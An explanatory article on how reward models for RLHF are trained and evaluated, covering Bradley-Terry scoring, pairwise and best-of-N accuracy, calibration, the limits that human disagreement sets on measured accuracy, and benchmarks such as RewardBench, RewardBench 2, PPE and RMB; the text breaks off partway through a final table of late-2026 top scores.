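# The accuracy of reward models and the limits of small hand checks

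## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to call one accurate?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on human judgements so that responses people would prefer get higher scores than ones they would not. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models from programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. RLHF needs a score for every response the language model generates during training. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an early application of RLHF to Reddit posts, training used a million summaries. People can't grade responses at that rate, so the reward model scores them instead, and how well RLHF works depends on how closely those scores match the judgements people would have made.

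RLHF has three steps. First, people compare responses. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as better. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to grade each one consistently.

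Second, a reward model learns to predict the winners. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

Third, the language model, called the policy in this role, trains on the scores. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses. In its summarization work, OpenAI found that pushing the score ever higher eventually made the summaries worse.

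A classic reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. It produces that number in a single pass and writes no text. A chain-of-thought reward model first writes a critique or reasoning, then gives a score or verdict. LLM judges (general language models instructed to grade answers) also explain first when given a well-known prompt reprinted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They write a short explanation, then choose one answer, the other, or a tie.

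### From comparisons to scores

People supply only winners and losers, while the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden positive strength p, and that a person comparing A with B picks A with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r lets the score take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A then gives

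P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid converts a gap of zero into 50%, a large positive gap into nearly 100% and a large negative gap into nearly 0%.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3. The gap is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that A would win 77% of such comparisons. Training confronts this prediction with the label through the loss

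loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the model to make the average loss over all pairs small. If the labeller chose A, the loss on this pair is about 0.26. If the labeller chose B, it is about 1.46. The size of the correction differs too. The pull on the gap equals the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen, 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, so confident mistakes move the model most.

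The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. If we add 10 to both, A has 11.5 and B has 10.3, but the gap is still 1.2, so the probability and the loss don't change. A score of 11.5 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and before the third step they shifted all scores to make the contractors' own written answers average 0. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the gap either. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

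The formula also rests on a fairly strong assumption about people's preferences. If 75% prefer A to B (odds of 3 to 1) and 75% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that the odds for A over C are 9 to 1, or 90%. Real preferences may not fit this pattern. They may even be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores can order every pair correctly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases still arrives at the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

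### Pairwise accuracy and ties

The simplest test of a reward model uses preference pairs that were not used in training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, works this way. Random guessing gets 50%, so the useful range is 50% to 100%.

A reward model's accuracy depends on where the labels come from. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, use both votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, and mechanical checks of correctness, such as running code against unit tests. Only the votes test whether a reward model predicts what people prefer, and the result depends on which people voted. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) cautions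 that training a model on its contractors' preferences does not guarantee that it will match those of any broader group.

Ties complicate the count. A person may find two responses equally good, and Frick and colleagues leave such pairs out. The reward model may also give both responses the same score. The accuracy formula in *Elephant in the Room* (2024) counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so equal scores count as an error. This has little effect on a model whose scores have many decimal places, but a model that gives whole-number scores can produce ties often.

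The way ties are scored can change how reward models rank. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models for video on 8,000 pairs and counted ties as errors. VideoReward came first with 73.3% and VisionReward seventh with 58.0%. But VisionReward tied on 21% of the pairs, and its accuracy on the rest was about 73%, level with VideoReward, which rarely ties. LiFT came last with 19.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but it tied on 61% of the pairs and was right on half of the rest. Excluding ties, however, overstates the accuracy of a model that ties on the hard pairs. Counting each tie as half a point, the average score for a coin toss, keeps the chance level at 50% and would give VisionReward 68.5% and LiFT 50%.

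### Picking the best of several

In use, a reward model often has to choose among more than two responses. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which that response is correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one good response and three bad ones for most prompts, so a random guess succeeds 25% of the time on those prompts. Frick and colleagues sample 32 responses from one language model and track how often the selected response is correct as the pool grows from 1 to 32. Chance accuracy in their test varies by prompt. If 40% of the sampled responses are correct, a random pick is correct 40% of the time.

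High pairwise accuracy does not guarantee a good pick. Take four responses whose true order is A, B, C, D:

| Response | True rank | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | −1.0 |

Suppose four responses to a prompt are, from best to worst, A, B, C and D. They make six pairs. A reward model that ranks B above A but orders the other five pairs correctly has a pairwise accuracy of 83%. It picks B as the best response, though, so if the same pattern held on every prompt, its best-of-four accuracy would be 0%. A model that always ranked the responses A, D, C, B would get only three of the six pairs right, no better than chance, but would select the best response every time.

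When each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, pairwise accuracy limits best-of-four accuracy more closely, but still leaves a wide range. Suppose a model orders 80% of the good-against-bad pairs correctly. It picks a bad response whenever it misorders at least one of a prompt's three pairs. It therefore picks wrongly on 20% of prompts if its errors come three to a prompt and on 60% if they come one to a prompt, so its best-of-four accuracy could be anything from 40% to 80%.

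Malik and colleagues separately score prompts that have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. They consider the spread because, in the third step of RLHF, a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would push the policy towards always answering "red".

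### Calibration

Accuracy uses only the order of the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula also turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and accuracy doesn't measure whether that probability is right. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives the higher-scored response an 80% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compares this to weather forecasts, where it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

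Tripling every score changes a reward model's predicted probabilities but not its accuracy, because the order of the scores stays the same. The gap of 1.2 from the earlier example becomes 3.6, which raises the predicted probability from 77% to 97%. If 77% was right, the model is now badly overconfident.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups the pairs by confidence, takes the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages these differences in proportion to group size. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on 100 pairs and gets 80 right, and 60% confidence on another 100 and gets 58 right. Its accuracy is 69%, and its calibration error is 6 points, the average of 10 and 2. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that the calculation goes wrong if pairs are grouped by the probability given to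 the recorded winner, because that response won in every pair. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

In practice, accuracy and calibration tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91% for three models on RewardBench, with calibration errors of 27%, 11% and 5%. Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two across reward models on RewardBench 2. It was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake there ruins an otherwise good answer. But *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that calibration error fell as the training labels became noisier, probably because the wrong labels made overconfident models less confident, not because they improved the models' rankings.

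Calibration matters to anyone deciding which verdicts to trust. For the four responses in the table, the extension of Bradley-Terry that Thies and colleagues use gives B a 46% chance of being the best and A a 42% chance, so the wrong response won by only four percentage points. *WildReward* (2026) reports that keeping only the pairs with a score gap above 0.2, about half of them, raised its model's accuracy to 87%.

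### Three uses of human labels

Human labels serve as training data, as a held-out test set and as a hand check. The training and test sets must not overlap, because a model can do well on pairs it has trained on without having learned anything general. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both. To test whether the reward model had merely learned the preferences of particular labellers, they also split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new labellers and 72.4% on labellers who had supplied training data. Both figures should be judged against a ceiling below 100%, because people often disagree about the same pair.

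In a hand check, a person labels a small sample to see whether a reward model's outputs are correct. Researchers also check benchmark labels this way. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a check of 50 RewardBench items, drawn from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in the field labelled each item, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time, so almost all of the errors on those items came from the reward models rather than from wrong labels.

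Li and colleagues needed a hand check for a different reason. No human had labelled their video pairs. Instead, they damaged each video in a known way, for instance by shuffling its segments, and counted the original as the winner. Raters checked 360 of the pairs and agreed with this label on 347. They also saw 64 pairs of identical clips and called every one a tie, which is some evidence that they were paying attention.

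Lambert suggests that developers consult a held-out set of 50 to 200 examples while they tune a reward model's training. Despite its size, this is a test set rather than a hand check. Once a developer has chosen the settings that score best on those examples, the score no longer measures how well the model will do on new ones.

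## How often do people agree with each other, and what limit does that set?

In the early RLHF studies, two people comparing the same pair of responses chose the same one roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Test labels come from such choices, so even a reward model that always picked the better response would score well below 100%. The size of the gap depends on why people disagree.

### Agreement in four early studies

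In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers still agreed with one another on only 72% of the comparisons in the training data. On summaries from one small model, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the labellers 77% of the time.

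When researchers compared two summaries of a post, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time if one summary came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post, but only about 65% of the time if both came from the same RLHF-trained model.

The larger of the project's two main reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. The reward model was right 70.8% of the time and another labeller 68.6%, a difference within sampling error. The majority vote of a group of other labellers was right 74.4% of the time. On summaries from an RLHF-trained model, the figures fell to 62.3% for the reward model and 60.4% for another labeller. On news articles, a kind of text the reward model had not trained on, they were 66.5% and 66.9%.

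InstructGPT's labellers handled a much wider range of tasks, but Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with each other at a similar rate, 72.6% of the time. A second team, which supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so agreement evidently did not depend on screening. The reward models' accuracy was not far below the first team's agreement rate, at 72.4% for labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% for other labellers.

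The AI company Anthropic took a looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers checked the quality of the workers' writing, but not of their labels. When they later compared labels, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Because this figure compares two different groups, it doesn't show how often crowdworkers agreed with each other.

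Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from their starting model, 70% on pairs from a model that used best-of-N sampling, and 67% on pairs from RLHF-trained models. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. OpenAI's summarization figures fit this explanation, because people agreed with each other less where the reward model was less accurate. A reward model can therefore seem to get worse as the policy improves, simply because the responses are harder to compare.

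Meta asked its annotators to rate how much better the preferred response was. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its reward models were most accurate on pairs marked "significantly better" and that accuracy fell steadily as the rated difference shrank, reaching its lowest on pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure". Meta considered accuracy on the clear pairs the most important for improving its chat model. Accuracy is also hard to compare across studies because the mix of clear and close pairs differs. For example, Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which removes many of the pairs that a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

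### From agreement to a ceiling

A simple model of labelling errors turns an agreement rate into a limit on measured accuracy. Suppose that every pair has one truly better response, that each label is right with probability h, and that one person's mistakes have no bearing on another's. Then

P(two people agree) = h² + (1 − h)².

The first term covers the cases where both are right. The second covers the cases where both are wrong, because with only two options they must then have chosen the same response. Now let a be the reward model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it scores the truly better response higher. If its errors are also independent of the labeller's,

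P(reward model agrees with one label) = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

Call the agreement rate between people A and the reward model's measured accuracy m. The two formulas then simplify to

2A − 1 = (2h − 1)² and 2m − 1 = (2a − 1)(2h − 1).

If people agree 73% of the time, 2A − 1 is 0.46. Its square root is 0.68, so h is about 0.84. If the reward model's measured accuracy is 70%, 2m − 1 is 0.40. Dividing by 0.68 gives 0.59, so a is just under 0.80. A perfect reward model (a = 1) would agree with 84% of the labels, so the model that scored 70% is 14 points below the ceiling.

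The same calculation for the published figures gives:

| Test | People agree | Implied accuracy of one label | Reward model's measured accuracy | Implied true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 68.6% | 80% | 70.8% | 84% |
| News summaries | 66.9% | 79% | 66.5% | 78% |
| InstructGPT, familiar labellers | 72.6% | 84% | 72.4% | 83% |
| InstructGPT, new labellers | 72.6% | 84% | 69.6% | 79% |

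On this reading, the reward models of 2020 and 2022 were about as accurate as a single labeller. But the estimates are less reliable because each assumption behind them fails to some extent.

### How a reward model can outdo its labellers

By the formulas above, a reward model agrees with individual people more often than they agree with each other whenever a is greater than h, because it makes fewer mistakes than a person does. If each person is right 84% of the time (h) and the reward model is right 95% of the time (a), the model agrees with each person about 81% of the time, while two people agree only 73% of the time.

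A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because training on many labels averages out their errors. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain a faithful summary and one that invents a fact, and that labellers choose the faithful summary in 84 of them. If nothing in the text predicts the 16 mistakes, the model can't learn to reproduce them. It keeps its loss low by scoring the faithful summary higher every time, which makes it right on all 100 pairs even though it agrees with only 84 of the labels.

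This may be why Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing from cleaning their data. Leaving out the labels people were less sure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement didn't help.

Averaging can't remove mistakes that people share. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Two people who fall for the same fake link agree with each other, so the formula counts their mistake as a correct label. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses with links then looks more accurate than it is. Bai and colleagues also found a few test items on which their reward models were confidently wrong. In the worst, a response that plainly admitted ignorance about US presidential elections scored lower than a fluent explanation with some wrong numbers.

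Shared habits are also a reason not to put Anthropic's 63% into the formula. Combined with the measured accuracy of 74%, it would imply that the reward model was right 97% of the time, which is hard to believe. The two figures come from different samples, but the crowdworkers probably also had habits in common that the researchers did not share, and the reward model probably learned them. On about 320 examples, the largest reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. It also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if it had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' individual errors.

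### Some pairs are harder than others

The calculation gives every pair the same h, which is plainly wrong for two pairs of summaries that Mansoor (2023) describes in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one and voted unanimously on the other.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and that people in effect toss a coin on the other 54%. Two people then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest, which again makes 73%. A perfect reward model can match a coin toss only half the time, so its ceiling is now 73% rather than 84%. A reward model with a measured accuracy of 70% matches 27 of every 100 labels by luck on the coin-toss pairs, so it must be right on 43 of the 46 clear pairs, or about 93%.

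These two cases are the extremes. For each pair, let g = 2h − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a unanimous choice. The agreement rate fixes the average of g², which is 0.46 here, but the ceiling depends on the average of g, which can be anywhere from 0.46 to √0.46, or about 0.68. So if people agree 73% of the time, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%, depending on how unevenly the disagreement is spread across pairs.

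In Stiennon and colleagues' data, replacing one labeller with the majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have risen to about 78% if all pairs were equally hard, and not at all if all disagreement came from coin-toss pairs. The result suggests that the ceiling for their data is near the top of the range, at a little over 80%, though it comes only from comparisons that several people had labelled.

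### What pooled ratings conceal

Majority votes make good labels, but they also make it easy to overrate a model. Suppose each person is right 84% of the time (h = 84%) and a reward model is equally accurate. The model agrees with a single person 73% of the time, which is also how often two people agree with each other. It agrees with the majority vote of three people 79% of the time, because that vote is right 93% of the time. A researcher who compared the 79% with the 73% would wrongly conclude that the model was more accurate than a person.

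He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this problem in published tests of LLM judges for software engineering. These judges rate one item on a scale instead of choosing between two, but the difficulty with pooled labels is the same. He and colleagues reanalysed three datasets:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people for content, conciseness and fluency
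- 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change in code), each rated by six people on how well it explains what changed and why
- 124 snippets of Java code, each rated for readability by nine students

They sorted the items in each dataset into high, partial and low agreement. For code summaries, these levels meant that all three ratings matched, two matched or none did. For commit messages, they meant that the six ratings were identical, spanned one point or spanned at least two. Unanimity is rare with nine raters, so for the readability dataset they used the share of raters who gave the median rating.

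They then made a fairer comparison. Researchers usually compare a judge with the mean or median of all the human ratings. He and colleagues used the median, but they also compared each person with the median of the other raters, so that people and judge both faced a pooled label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for anything worse. For ratings of how well commit messages explain why a change was made, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

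| Agreement among raters | Share of messages | Between raters | One rater with the median of the others | GPT-4 with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| High | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Partial | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Low | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

GPT-4's overall score of 0.75 is higher than the 0.69 between raters but slightly lower than 0.78, which is the fairer comparison. It falls short most clearly on the messages that all six people rated identically, where the right answer is least in doubt. Alpha penalizes disagreement heavily when nearly all the ratings are the same, though, so the 0.58 for these messages probably exaggerates the problem. On the most disputed messages, GPT-4 still leads by 0.06, but the difference is not statistically significant.

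Even the fairer comparison can make a model's judgement look superhuman on disputed items, because selecting items on which particular raters disagreed ensures that those raters do badly. On the code summaries whose content ratings all differed, the raters' agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45. To measure the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put one of the three raters in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with only 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo, measured in the same way.

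Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the fairer human baseline, although the difference for readability was not statistically significant. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently do better. Neither did two systems that combine ratings from several AI agents, although both systems did well on readability.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

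People often disagree without anyone being mistaken, but the error model treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a Reddit post by a bride who is anxious about shopping for a dress. One summary captured the general situation but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was entirely accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. They had been told to value both accuracy and the essence of the post, with no fixed rule for trading one off against the other.

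The formula is misleading when people's tastes differ. Suppose that 70% of people always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, so the formula gives an h of 70%, as if 30% of the labels were mistakes. A reward model that always scores the short answer higher agrees with 70% of labels, so the formula puts its true accuracy at 100%. But the model is wrong for the same 30% of people every time, and collecting more labels won't help them. The 70% is also not a real limit, because a reward model could reach 100% if its input showed which kind of person was asking.

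We can't use an agreement rate to tell this case from one in which everyone has the same taste but makes mistakes 30% of the time. Asking the same people again would help, because their mistakes are more likely to change than their tastes. Discussion can help too. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from oversights or unclear standards, though they may also have persuaded each other. A small research team with a shared goal is also likely to agree more than a wider group of users would. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists presumptions behind RLHF, including that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences.

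*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models do when the right answer depends on the user. Its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society each come from a different user, in a dataset that lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, and was told to address the points on the user's list in one and avoid them in the other. The answer meant to address those points counts as the better one.

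Each pair was meant to contain two answers of similar general quality that differed only in how well they suited the user. Human raters largely confirmed this. On a five-point scale, the winning answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the losing answers averaged 1.4 to 1.5. But the losing answers also scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a reward model could do better than chance without using any information about the user.

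By default, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user. The best of 17 general reward models and LLM judges was Gemini 3 Flash itself, with an accuracy of 72% on arts, 76% on lifestyle and 76% on society. The best classic reward model, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2, reached 66%, 72% and 75%. The 20-billion-parameter version did worse in all three areas. When Gemini 3 Flash also received the user's history and list of points, its accuracy rose to 98–99%.

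The labels were almost perfectly predictable, but the reward model lacked information about the user. A developer who saw only the 76% might wrongly conclude that the labels were noisy and the reward model was close to its ceiling. Adding the user's earlier posts directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues recovered the loss, and often improved on the original accuracy, by training a separate model to turn the posts into a list of what the user probably wanted.

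Ma and colleagues also tested whether writing style alone could identify the winning answers. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" picked the winner with 61% to 65% accuracy, so style is somewhat predictive. But when another model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six classic reward models changed by at most about two points, which suggests that they relied mainly on content.

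The benchmark can't show how much of the disagreement among real labellers comes from taste, because no user chose between the two answers. The scores are also near-perfect partly because Gemini 3 Flash was recognizing answers it had written to fit the list.

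## How are reward models tested at scale, and how well do they do?

Researchers compare reward models on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses with the right choice already marked. The five main sets are RewardBench, from *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024); its successor, RewardBench 2; the two test sets of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues; and *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They differ most in who or what decides the right choice, and a person chose the winner of every pair in only one of them.

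| Test | Source of prompts | What decides the right answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly older tests of language models | How each pair was built, plus human checks | 2,985 pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly real questions to chatbots | Programs, language models and human checks, depending on the subject | 1,865 prompts, most with four responses |
| PPE human preference | Users of Chatbot Arena | One user's vote | 16,038 pairs |
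| PPE correctness | Five older tests with checkable answers | Answer keys and programs | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each |
| RMB | Real questions to chatbots | GPT-4's ratings | Over 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-N lists |

### Where the right answers come from

In most RewardBench pairs, the winner is clear from the sources of the two responses. In the easiest chat pairs, an answer from GPT-4 Turbo beats one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Working code beats code with a bug, and a reference solution to a math problem beats a language model's wrong one. In the safety pairs, a refusal beats a harmful answer, or a helpful answer beats a needless refusal.

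The original headline score included a fifth part of older preference datasets, such as OpenAI's summary comparisons. Lambert and colleagues gave this part half the weight of each other part because its labels were noisy, so it counted for one-ninth of the total. ArmoRM, a classic reward model, led the open models with 89.0%. It scored 97% on chat and on reasoning but 74% on the older preference data.

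By 2025 the best open models had reached 95% on RewardBench, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which left little room to tell them apart. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The responses come from 20 models, which matters because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from. The right answer depends on the subject:

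- **Factuality (475 prompts):** GPT-4o labels responses as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checks the result.
- **Focus (495):** A language model alters the prompt slightly, and responses to the altered versions count as wrong. The researchers checked this method but not every item.
- **Safety (450):** GPT-4o applies written rules about what to refuse, and people verified every item.
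- **Mathematics (183):** The most common answer among several models' attempts counts as correct, and people verified every item.
- **Precise instructions (160):** A program checks a constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence. People checked that meeting it had not spoiled the response.
- **Ties (102):** The researchers wrote questions with several right answers, with some help from AI.

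The final score is the plain average of the six subjects, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Malik and colleagues avoided using people's votes because preferences are subjective. A score of 84% therefore means that a reward model usually finds the response that meets a defined standard, not that it agrees with people 84% of the time.

RMB tests reward models on 49 kinds of request, with labels from GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good response should have, then rated each response on a five-point scale. RMB pairs responses whose ratings differ by less than 2.5 points, because a larger gap would make the choice too easy. It also has best-of-N lists, in which a reward model must score one winner above every loser.

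Zhou and colleagues had three people compare a random sample of 200 pairs. The three people agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. In the same check on RewardBench, people agreed with 74.8% and 89.1% of the labels, respectively. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other in the early RLHF studies.

A reward model that matches GPT-4 may not match people equally well. GPT-4o picked the same winner as GPT-4 on 81.5% of RMB's helpfulness pairs. If people agree with GPT-4 on 75.4% of them, GPT-4o could agree with people on anywhere from 57% to 94% of pairs, depending on how often GPT-4o and people disagree with GPT-4 on the same pairs. If their disagreements with GPT-4 are independent, GPT-4o would agree with people on 66% of pairs.

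PPE's human-preference set avoids this problem because its labels are votes by the people who wrote the prompts. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, balanced across 20 leading models. They removed personal and harmful material and kept a random sample of 16,038. About 45% of the prompts are not in English. Each pair has only one vote, so users' mistakes and personal tastes remain in the labels.

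PPE's correctness set has no such noise. Its questions cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following, and one of four language models answered each. Frick and colleagues generally dropped questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. For pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per question, each with one right and one wrong answer. Both answers come from the same model, so a reward model can't succeed by identifying the better language model. In 2024 the best reward model averaged 69%, and nothing they tested scored above 63% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

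### What a second model's filter does to a score

RewardBench 2's factuality labels come from two language models. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Malik and colleagues grouped them into sets of four with one accurate response each. They then asked Claude which response in each set was most accurate and dropped the sets where it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of them. They spot-checked the results, but no person labelled the whole dataset.

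A filter like this removes hard questions as well as wrong labels. Suppose that 60 of every 100 sets are clear and both models pick the right response on them, while Claude's choice on the other 40 is effectively random. If Claude's choice matches GPT-4o's on 10 of those 40, the filter keeps 70 sets, 60 of which are clear. A reward model that gets every clear set right and guesses on the rest would score 70% before the filter and 89% after it.

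The filter also can't catch mistakes that both models make. A reward model that shares those mistakes gets credit for them, and one trained on GPT-4o's judgements is especially likely to share them. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, including the Tulu mix, which consists of 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o. When they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model trained on Tulu scored 75.4% on factuality and the other scored 62.5%. The gap was similar for other starting models. The Tulu data may teach more about factual accuracy, but a reward model that had learned GPT-4o's habits would show the same advantage.

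The labels also seem to depend on the instructions given to the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer in every set that passed the filter, yet it scored only 73.3% on factuality when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge. The test used different instructions, either to choose the best of the four answers or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Tied ratings, which earn partial credit, may explain some of the drop.

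A high factuality score therefore shows agreement with GPT-4o on questions where Claude once agreed too. To claim agreement with people, researchers would need human labels, including for the 30% that the filter removed.

### Why a model can score 95% on one test and 64% on another

The same reward models do much worse on PPE than on RewardBench. These figures come from Liu and colleagues and, for QRM, from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026):

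| Classic reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0% | 72.5% | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | – | 76.7% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

Disagreement among people explains part of the drop. If labellers agree as often as InstructGPT's did, the ceiling on accuracy is 73% to 84%. Chatbot Arena users may agree less often, since they had no shared instructions. The responses are also closer in quality, because Frick and colleagues chose popular, strong models, most of which had already been through RLHF, while many of RewardBench's chat pairs compare a strong model's response with a weak one's.

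Scores are also low on PPE correctness, where INF-ORM again gets about 64%. Noisy votes can't explain these scores, because every pair has one right answer. Telling a model's right answers from its own wrong ones is evidently much harder than spotting the intended flaw in a RewardBench pair.

Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on seven newer test sets did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

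PPE's votes also separate reward models less than the other tests do. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own models on several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes. But they had made three of the models bad on purpose by training them on reversed labels, and without those three, the correlation in their published scores is only about 0.46. One of the three scored 41% on RewardBench 2 and the best of the 17 scored 73%, but on PPE's votes they scored 62% and 63%.

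### The best scores in late 2026

The highest published scores for each kind of model are spread over several papers. The RewardBench 2 figures below come from *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), and the others come from Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison. Wang and colleagues' September 2026 table has no higher scores on PPE.

| Test | Classic reward model | Chain-of-thought reward model | General model as judge |
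|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 71.0% (RM-R1, 32B) | 81.1% (Qwen3.5-27B) |
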